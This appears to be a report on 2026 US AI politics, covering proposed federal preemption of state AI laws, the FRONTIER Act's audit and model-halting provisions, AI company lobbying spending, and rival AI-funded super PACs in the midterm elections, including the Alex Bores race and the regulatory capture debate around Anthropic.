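The executive order left it mainly to Congress to override state AI laws, and on March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA welcomed the plan's urgency, while EPIC said it offered little protection. The framework has no legal force, and Republicans still needed Democratic votes to enact it.

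Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried to win those votes by offering federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. On June 4, they and two more members from each party released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

The draft would have put a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the clause to cancel a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on labeling AI content. The office said that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could still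 enforce the new federal standards.

In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks much like those California requires, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, would have received a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year, and would have licensed private auditors, known as independent verification organizations. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, these audits would have been stronger than the ones in Illinois because they would also have judged whether a company's safety plan was good enough. The draft did not require companies to act on the auditor's advice, though a Trahan aide said the final bill would.

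Safety advocates disagreed about the trade. The policy writer Anton Leicht thought it would start building the federal institutions needed to govern AI, and that waiting for a Democratic Congress would waste time. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. His group ran ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to drop it. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge other state laws in court.

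The parties' leaders were no more enthusiastic. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterms, and some senior Republicans already thought the preemption clause was too narrow. Industry and labor groups also criticized the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Company lobbying was therefore only one of several reasons the strongest federal safety proposal with sponsors in both parties stalled.

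### The FRONTIER Act and its rewrite

On July 23 the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which keeps the frontier safety portion of the June draft but leaves out the parts on jobs, education and research. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold California uses.

The largest developers would face continuing assessments by licensed auditors, who would check that their safety frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk. The bill would also make the secretary of commerce the only federal official who could suspend or restrict the development or release of a model because it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) explains that the secretary would have to justify the order at a fast hearing if the developer demanded one, and that the developer could then go to court. Violating an order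 would cost up to $10 million per day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

In a policy blueprint published in early June, OpenAI asked for mandatory testing by CAISI but said the center should not be able to "approve or block deployments". Two months later, a bipartisan bill would have given the secretary the power to halt a model in an emergency, a power that governors in California and New York had refused to sign into law.

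The preemption clause, section 9(b), was narrower than the one in June. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes it as barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for minors and control over their own purchasing. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill.

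On November 19, two weeks after Democrats won the House, Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill. It switches to "floor preemption", which overrides only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. Politico reported that she may move the bill without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

A federal floor is simple to apply when two laws differ only in degree, such as a 72-hour and a 15-day deadline for reporting the same incident. It is harder to apply when they do different things. If a state required fewer audits but let injured people sue, a court would have to decide which law is "more protective". Companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law, so a floor does little to solve the problem they have complained about since 2025.

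Bills that Congress has not passed by January 3 expire, so Trahan will have to reintroduce hers. Losing Obernolte's support would not matter much in a House with 260 Democrats, but it would matter in the Senate, where Democrats need Republican votes to end a filibuster, and at the White House. The rewrite makes the bill easier for Democrats to support but harder to enact while Trump is president.

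### Should there be one national rule?

The best argument for a single national rule is that, without one, the strictest large state sets the rule for the whole country, including people who have no vote there. This happens because a developer trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, and training a different one for each state would be expensive. OpenAI's point that federal experts are better equipped than state offices also favors a single rule.

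Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, made a related case at a Washington panel on December 1 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He said that states may define AI products differently, and that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they could use to do it. Large companies can pay lawyers to sort this out, but smaller ones may pull out of some states.

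CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how much he thinks state laws slow adoption. It provides very little information about what companies spend to comply with those laws.

The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025. States enacted 131 of them, but hardly any were safety laws for frontier developers. The three frontier laws that states have signed so far, in California, New York and Illinois, share most of their content because the later two copied the first.

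The best argument against a single federal rule is that Congress may set one and then fail to update it. The veto points that make a federal AI law hard to pass would make it just as hard to strengthen, and states could not fill the gap in the meantime. At the same panel, Fiefia, the Utah Republican, said of a three-year preemption clause that "three years is a lifetime in AI". States also acted first on most of the safety rules that now appear in federal bills. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them, and to leave courts to resolve direct conflicts.

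Whether preemption is a good idea depends heavily on what Congress offers in exchange. The 2025 moratorium offered nothing in return, and it covered laws on child safety and artists' rights that have little to do with how a company trains a model. The FRONTIER Act as introduced offered more than any state had enacted. Someone mainly worried about catastrophic risk could reasonably have accepted it, since it would have replaced transparency laws with tougher audits and an emergency power to halt a model. But that power would be much less useful under a commerce secretary who did not want to use it, and an administration that had just asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard might well have appointed one.

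### What the companies spent

The seven companies that matter most in this fight reported the following federal lobbying totals for 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Company | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Amazon | 4.4 | – | – |
| Google | 2.9 | 3.6 | – |
| Microsoft | about 2.3 | 2.7 | – |
| Nvidia | – | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
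| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Dashes mark missing data, not zeros. First-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and most second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta's third-quarter total comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the other three third-quarter totals come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Microsoft's first-quarter figure is an estimate from its half-year total of about $5 million, which Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports, citing the Financial Times.

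Amazon reported spending $4.6 million on lobbying in the last quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Google usually spends more than $3 million a quarter, and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

The frontier labs' lobbying spending is growing fastest, but from a small base. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and more than four times as much a year later. Even in its record third quarter of 2026, it spent about a third of what Meta did.

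Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for six of the seven companies (all but Amazon) in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress (*Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day*, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 111 and Meta had 86. Issue One puts Alphabet's second-quarter spending at $5.3 million, while Axios gives $3.6 million for Google. Munis (2026), in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*, notes that Alphabet files through several subsidiaries, which probably explains most of the gap.

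Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined third-quarter spending of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own filings total $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting. Companies may report under the lobbying law's definition, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, or under the tax code's, as Nvidia does, and the two do not count exactly the same activities.

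Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The total covers income that outside firms reported receiving from clients and excludes what companies spent on their own lobbying staff. It includes income from any filing that mentions terms such as "robotics", "big data" or "self-driving". If a client paid a firm to work on both AI and taxes, Bloomberg Government may have counted the whole fee.

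Some of the $130 million came from groups other than AI companies and their allies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which lobbied for stronger copyright protection against AI developers, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as Andreessen Horowitz did. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid its outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

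These figures do not show how much anyone spent on preemption, because the filings do not divide the total by subject. Anthropic's $2.1 million for the third quarter of 2026 covered AI clauses in a children's safety bill, chip export controls, Trump's order renaming AI "superintelligence", and who should pay for data centers' electricity, among many other subjects. OpenAI's filing for the same quarter listed copyright, cybersecurity tests, and antitrust protection for companies that share safety information.

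Total lobbying spending does not rise and fall with the fight over the moratorium. Axios (2025) reports that Meta spent $8 million in the first quarter of 2025 and $5.8 million in the second, when the moratorium was moving through Congress. Its lobbyists worked that spring on misinformation, radio spectrum, trade and children's safety as well as AI. Meta may have pushed hard for the moratorium in the second quarter despite the lower total, but its filing does not show whether it did.

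Most of the biggest spenders wanted preemption, and the groups that organized against it have far smaller budgets. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That overstates the imbalance. The music industry's spending is a counterexample, and Anthropic, one of the fastest-growing spenders, opposed the ten-year moratorium and backed California's safety law.

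### Why so much money lost

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the most thorough study of this question, suggests that the moratorium's defeat was less surprising than it looked. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues asked a sample of Washington lobbyists which issues they had been working on, and followed 98 of those issues from 1999 to 2002. After four years, government policy had not changed at all on about 60% of them. The amount of money on each side was a poor predictor of which side won.

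Part of their explanation is that people who defend existing policy have a large advantage, whoever they are. Opponents of a proposal only have to raise doubts, find one place in the process to stop it, and wait for Congress to move on. Another part is that the sides in a lobbying fight are usually mixed, with rich and poor groups allied, so the money is not all on one side.

Until 2025 states were free to pass their own AI laws, so the companies seeking preemption were the ones trying to change the status quo. Governors of both parties, state legislators, child safety groups, musicians, AI safety organizations and Steve Bannon's wing of the Republican Party opposed them. Several of these opponents had influence over voters, which senators valued more than lobbyists' arguments. Governors can criticize senators in their home states, and Bannon can turn Republican voters against them.

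The study drew its issues from what lobbyists were already working on, so it could not detect cases where companies kept a subject off the agenda. Baumgartner and colleagues also pointed out that existing policy already reflects earlier victories by the wealthy, so the wealthy often win when policy doesn't change. The study also predates the super PACs that now spend tens of millions of dollars on behalf of a single industry.

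Newer research explains why companies keep lobbying even though they often lose. Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied all federal energy legislation in the 2007–2008 Congress and the sector's lobbying on it. She estimated that lobbying spending changed a bill's chance of passing very slightly but returned more than 130% on average, because the policies were worth so much to the companies.

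The same arithmetic applies to preemption. Issue One reports that eight large technology companies spent $36 million on all federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. Suppose overriding state AI laws were worth $5 billion to them, an invented figure but a modest one for companies of their size. Spending the whole $36 million on that goal would then have been worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by even one percentage point. So the lobbying may have made sense despite the 99–1 defeat, and the companies have little reason to stop.

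Industry influence also mattered more than the final votes suggest. The industry's request got into a House-passed bill without at least one of the bill's supporters noticing, and within a year it came back in an executive order, a White House framework and a bipartisan draft. Few groups can get a rejected idea in front of Congress that often. But Trump and many Republicans also wanted a light national standard for their own reasons, such as competition with China, so some of the companies' effort went into persuading people who already agreed with them. The companies failed where they needed votes from anyone else.

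If the companies still want preemption when Democrats take over in January 2027, they will be asking a less friendly Congress to change the law. If they want to avoid a strong federal safety law, they will be defending the status quo, which Baumgartner and colleagues found to be an advantage.

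## AI super PACs in the 2026 elections

Election spending, unlike lobbying, can change who holds office. In the 2026 midterms, two rival networks of super PACs, both with money from the AI industry, spent tens of millions of dollars on House and Senate races. One wanted light federal rules and the other stricter oversight.

### The two networks

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, copied a plan that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 the crypto super PAC Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC*. Fairshake spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a progressive Democrat, in California's Senate primary, and $40 million helping to unseat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. It backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races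 where it spent at least $100,000. A lobbyist for an AI safety group told the paper that members of both parties were scared the AI industry would do the same.

The two groups share a strategist, Josh Vlasto, and two major donors, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Leading the Future funds Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans, so that it has allies in Congress whichever party wins. In October 2026 it added Building the Future, which supports candidates who favor data centers. The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. It opposes state AI rules and urged Congress to adopt the White House's March 2026 framework, which called for preempting them, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

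Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $50.1 million in contributions for 2025. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, and the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. Andreessen and Horowitz together gave another $25 million in February 2026.

That makes about $75 million, but many news reports put the total at $125 million. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) takes the higher figure from federal filings, but that figure probably counts some of the money twice. The 2025 filing lists the venture firm's $50 million gift under the firm's name and again in a note attributing half to each founder, so adding up every line turns it into $100 million. The lower total also fits the committee's finances. It had paid out about $52 million by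 the end of the campaign (Koltai, 2026) and had just over $20 million left, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, set up the Public First network to counter Leading the Future. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, funds three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and a third, also called Public First, mostly passes money to the other two.

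Anthropic, the network's largest known donor, gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that Public First Action cannot use either gift to influence the election of any candidate. But the gifts can still free other donors' money for elections by paying for staff and issue campaigns that those donors would otherwise have to fund.

Those other donors are mostly unknown. Public First Action said on June 30 that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so about $60 million came from people or groups that the nonprofit does not have to name. Carson has said that they include employees of OpenAI, Google and X, according to an article that Rep. Lieu's office posted. Citation Needed's *Public First* counts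 $3.2 million from Anthropic's staff in the super PACs' filings, including $1 million from Dario Amodei.

The following table shows what each super PAC spent on ads and other direct support or opposition in federal races.

| Super PAC | Network | Total | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | $18.8m | $8.2m against Alex Bores |
| American Mission | Leading the Future | $16.3m | Supporting Darline Graham and other Republicans |
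| Building the Future | Leading the Future | $2.5m | Supporting Darline Graham |
| Jobs and Democracy | Public First | $18.5m | $15.0m for Alex Bores |
| Defending Our Values | Public First | $7.9m | $1.5m for Carlos De La Cruz and smaller sums for other Republicans |

Three of these totals run through December 1, 2026, and come from Transformer trackers that compile federal filings: *Think Big*, *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* and *Defending Our Values PAC* (all 2026). The totals for American Mission and Building the Future come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

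By these figures, Leading the Future's super PACs spent about $38 million and Public First's about $26 million. Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, gives much higher totals of at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, which supplied its own figure. The higher totals probably include overheads, nonprofit campaigns and gifts to other committees. For example, Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI bills, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

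By October 20, groups favoring lighter rules had spent about $34 million and groups favoring stronger safeguards about $39 million, according to CNBC's tally of all the committees, which UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reported. On any of these counts, advocates of stricter rules had funding comparable to their opponents', unlike in the fight over preemption.

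Leading the Future is even-handed between the parties, but its donors also give elsewhere. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million to all causes over the cycle and the Brockmans contributed $50 million, both mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

### Ads that do not mention AI

Koltai looked at more than 300 online video ad campaigns. Leading the Future paid for both a Think Big ad that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", and an American Mission ad that called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also ran ads for and against Trump's politics, depending on the audience. None of the ads she describes mentions AI.

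Most viewers could not have known that the ads were part of a dispute about AI policy, so a win for one of these candidates is very weak evidence of what voters think of AI rules. The super PACs' spending is also hard to trace. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, has filed a complaint alleging that Think Big and American Mission each reported paying almost all the money it spent to a single company created shortly after the super PAC itself. The group argues in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* that this hides who really received the money.

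Meta concentrated on state races, setting aside $20 million for a super PAC in California and $45 million for another, the American Technology Excellence Project. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes corporate election spending, says the aim is to push back against state lawmakers who support AI regulation. The totals above exclude this $65 million because none of it appears in federal filings.

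Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC, launched in June 2026 with money from tech workers to counter Leading the Future. It wants strong AI safety rules and protections for workers. It spent over $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. Sitting members of Congress rarely lose, but Public First can also claim to have helped defeat one. Its super PAC Jobs and Democracy spent about $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, according to Transformer, and he lost to Manny Rutinel, a Democrat.

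### The race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. He was running in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Think Big's ads attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration enforcement agency ICE, and urged voters to "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE". Bores said he had left Palantir because of that work. But Transformer noted that he had owned Palantir stock until January 2026, which gave the hypocrisy charge some basis. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, was one of Leading the Future's backers.

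Federal filings show that Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores and that Jobs and Democracy spent $15.03 million for him. Other totals differ because journalists counted on different dates or included different groups. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) counts $19 million spent in support of Bores, because it includes other groups that favor AI safety rules.

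On June 23 Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, by about 39% to 35%. Lasher had endorsements from Governor Hochul and from Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. If Bloomberg's money counts as spending against Bores, outside groups spent about $18 million to stop him and between $15 million and $19 million to elect him, which is roughly equal, and Lasher was the favorite anyway. The $8 million of attack ads could have decided a four-point race, but nobody can show that they did.

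The result also did little for Leading the Future's policy goals, because the seat went to a supporter of AI regulation despite the $8 million the group had spent. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, and Rogelberg reports that he promised to pursue the same agenda as Bores. In his victory speech he told the two companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White argues that one junior member of the House could do little to shape federal AI law, and that both networks were mostly using the Bores race to send a message to other candidates. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future warns politicians it will go after them if they push for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First promises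 to support them if they do.

The warning hurt the network and its donors. After the primary, many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's donations, and he backed out of giving another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, distanced himself from it in October and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Bores thinks the attacks helped make AI an issue, and they certainly helped bring in $15 million on his side.

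### The results in November

By Bloomberg's count two days after the election, 41 of the 48 candidates that Leading the Future backed had won seats in Congress, and two of its races were still uncalled. Public First had backed 17 candidates, of whom 10 had won. These win rates, about 85% and 59%, mostly reflect which races each network entered.

Leading the Future preferred to back likely winners. In March it spent $747,550 supporting Gober and $511,025 supporting Jessica Steinmann in Texas Republican primaries. Both won more than half the vote, which avoided runoffs, and Transformer concluded from this that neither race had been close. Public First's three candidates in Texas that day all went to runoffs, which they won in May. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, finished just over 1,000 votes ahead after Public First spent $1.6 million on her primary, according to Axios' *OpenAI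 has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Her race is the most plausible case of either network's money deciding a result, because the margin was so small that almost anything could have changed it. Foushee now co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI.

The same pattern continued in the fall. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. By WIRED's count, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. House incumbents normally win more than 90% of the time, so a committee that backs them in safe districts can have an excellent record without changing any result.

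A Democratic wave then distorted the remaining results. Stan cites Fortune's finding that most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. In Florida's 25th district, Public First spent about $1.6 million helping Scott Singer win the Republican primary, but he lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Think Big had supported with about $310,000. The result favored Leading the Future, but Moskowitz might well have won without its help in such a good year for Democrats.

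Leading the Future spent heavily in only one competitive general election, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future spent $5.2 million to support her, according to federal filings, although news reports at the time put the total between $4.1 million and $4.8 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Two other Republicans whom American Mission backed with more than $500,000 each, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost.

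Flint's case shows why the network preferred primaries. He beat Al Olszewski by 30 points in the Republican primary after American Mission spent $877,000 on ads. Olszewski said in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) that a grassroots candidate had no chance of matching that spending. In November, Flint had to face Democrats in a bad year for his party, and Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him.

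Public First lost more often than Leading the Future, but two of its winners may matter more than most of Leading the Future's. Wiener and Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law as a state legislator, are both going to the House, and both have written AI laws and fought companies over them. Many of Leading the Future's winners have little record on AI. One exception is Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the FRONTIER Act. American Mission spent $260,000 supporting him in May, before he released the draft bill, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned tracker.

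### Did AI move votes?

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling from an unnamed pollster in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

Some politicians and strategists conclude that AI helped to decide the election. Bores told Miller and colleagues that allying with the worst parts of the industry was "just kryptonite for a campaign". Miller and colleagues report that Democrats who won governor's and Senate races in Texas and Ohio had campaigned on voters' unease about data centers. One of them was Sherrod Brown, who is returning to the Senate after crypto money helped to unseat him in 2024. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, agreed that her party's message about beating China on AI had failed.

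Others doubt it. In June, Kovacevich told Rogelberg that he was not convinced AI was a top priority for voters. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, had found that AI was gaining importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. Democrats also won in places where AI was not a prominent issue, and Miller and colleagues themselves say that Republicans faced strong national headwinds.

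Exit polling cannot settle this. A voter who says an issue mattered may have chosen the same candidate without it, and people often name issues that justify a choice they have already made. The question also combined AI with data centers, and someone angry about an electricity bill may have no opinion on whether outside auditors should test frontier models.

The local ballot measures are better evidence because they covered a single issue. Stan reports that voters went against data centers in 40 of 41. That is strong evidence of opposition to data centers, but much weaker evidence of how voters view frontier AI laws. Researchers could test whether the issue moved votes for Congress by comparing vote swings in similar districts with and without a planned data center.

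Polling on AI itself points the same way as the ballot measures. In a CNBC survey this fall, 52% of registered voters said companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32% said they should continue. Support for constraint is therefore broad, but it is unclear how many people would change their vote over it.

Members of Congress will act on their beliefs about the election, whether or not those beliefs are true. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told Bloomberg that members will be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of super PACs. If he is right, the industry's election money had less effect than the public's reaction to the industry.

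### What campaign money buys

Decades of political science research on what donors get for their money help explain why Leading the Future spent so much on candidates who were going to win.

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing and mail. On average, contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections, where most voters already know which party they prefer. The paper did find effects in primaries, where every candidate belongs to the same party and voters have less information to base their choice on.

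By CNBC's count, about 74% of the AI groups' money went to primaries. Sledge attributes the networks' low spending in the fall to a retreat from an angry public, and two of Leading the Future's donors did pull back, which partly supports this. But a strategist who had read the research would have planned from the start to spend most of the money on primaries, and Leading the Future gave the same explanation.

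An ad for a candidate in a safe seat won't change who wins, but it may earn the candidate's gratitude. Kalla and Broockman tested a version of this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organization tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and members of the organization who lived in their districts. All of these members had donated to campaigns, but the organization revealed this only to some offices, chosen at random. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices knew the attendees were donors.

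Because the organization chose the offices at random, the difference must come from the mention of donations. But the experiment measured only who got a meeting, not what the official did afterwards, and the donors were ordinary members of an advocacy group. A super PAC that had just spent $1 million on an official's behalf would presumably find it at least as easy to get a meeting, but no one has run that experiment.

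Evidence that money changes votes in Congress is weaker. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and roll-call votes. In roughly three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to have the opposite of the expected effect. A legislator's party, beliefs and constituents explained far more of the voting. The review predates super PACs and does not cover bills that never reach a vote, where a donor's access may matter most.

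This research suggests looking beyond election results when assessing AI super PACs, for example at whether politicians avoid AI regulation because they fear an attack. The clearest candidate for such deterrence is Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act, though she had other reasons for it, and Illinois has since passed a stricter law. Interviews with legislative staff would be the best way to find out which ideas politicians have quietly dropped.

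Evidence is mixed so far on whether candidates change position after receiving super PAC support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governor's race, and he then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. McAdams, one of the largest Democratic beneficiaries, now wants "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, emphasizes innovation and competitiveness, which is closer to what the network wants. But these statements show a change only if the candidate previously held a different view.

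Votes in the new Congress will be more informative. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat whom Think Big supported with $1.1 million, had already introduced a bill that critics called too friendly to industry, so his vote for preemption would reflect his existing views more than the money's influence. Members with no earlier record on AI are a better test. If those Leading the Future supported vote for preemption much more often than similar members it ignored, the money probably influenced their votes.

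These members may be too few to pass anything. With about 173 Republicans in the House, preemption would need roughly 45 Democratic votes, and Think Big supported only 16 Democrats, not all of whom will be in the House. Stopping a safety law is much easier because Republicans will have 44 senators, three more than they need to sustain a filibuster. The votes of a few grateful senators could therefore decide whether a bill survives. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

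Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News in September that the spending was "absolutely going to pay off once the new Congress takes office". He may be right that it will pay off by blocking legislation, but as of early December 2026 this is still a prediction.

### Is Anthropic trying to hold back its rivals?

Anthropic funds the side that wants more regulation of companies like itself, and some people doubt its motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state rules that was damaging start-ups. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that AI rules could become a "moat" that protects established companies because newcomers cannot afford to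 comply.

Sacks spoke for an administration that later fell out with Anthropic over the military's use of its models, and wealthy investors also back his side. But his theory of regulatory capture deserves to be taken seriously, because it is nearly the same as Stigler's and because Anthropic already publishes the safety policies that the state laws require.

When Anthropic announced its first donation, it said that "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less" (Anthropic, 2026). It also argued that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, which would exempt small companies. In July it went further and asked for mandatory testing, independent evaluation, civil penalties, and government authority to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

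The record on state laws mostly supports Anthropic on the narrow question of whether it sought rules that would shut out start-ups. A company with that aim would ask for expensive duties that apply to everyone. Anthropic asked for a milder SB 1047, and the California law it later endorsed puts its main duties only on large developers. The companies that have to comply are Anthropic's largest competitors, which can easily afford the legal costs.

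A power to block models would be a greater sacrifice for Anthropic, because it makes some of the strongest models and officials might well block those first. But Anthropic might also gain from a law that forced every developer to be as careful as it was in April 2026, when it gave up sales by limiting a model with strong hacking abilities to selected organizations. Supporting such a law would be self-interested, but it would also serve the public if the danger is real.

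The accusation is most plausible on China policy. Anthropic wants tighter controls on advanced chips and a crackdown on unauthorized distillation. These policies would hurt Chinese developers most, and those developers sell cheap competing models. Anthropic justifies the policies on national security grounds, and there are good arguments for them, but they would help its business even if it had no safety concerns.

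Anthropic's public statements can't show whether it is sincere or calculating, because it would say it wanted safety in either case. The changes to bills that its lobbyists request in private would be more useful evidence, especially on points that would burden it more than its competitors. If Anthropic campaigned for outside audits in public while asking legislators to let developers choose friendly auditors, that would support Sacks. If it kept backing officials' power to block models after one of its own had been blocked, that would be hard to explain as an attempt to keep out competitors. Its support for candidates offers another test, because Wiener has previously wanted stricter rules than Anthropic did and may again.

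## AI companies' hiring of former officials

AI companies hire people who have worked with officials now in office. Critics call this movement between government and industry the revolving door. OpenAI is the best case to study because since 2024 it has built a policy team with close ties to both parties.

### OpenAI's policy team

Chris Lehane, the Democratic strategist behind "reverse federalism", joined OpenAI in 2024 and runs its global affairs. According to Lapowsky's *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*, he previously handled scandals for Bill Clinton's White House, helped Airbnb resist local housing rules, and set up the crypto super PAC Fairshake. Some OpenAI employees were stunned when they read about his methods in the *New Yorker* that October.

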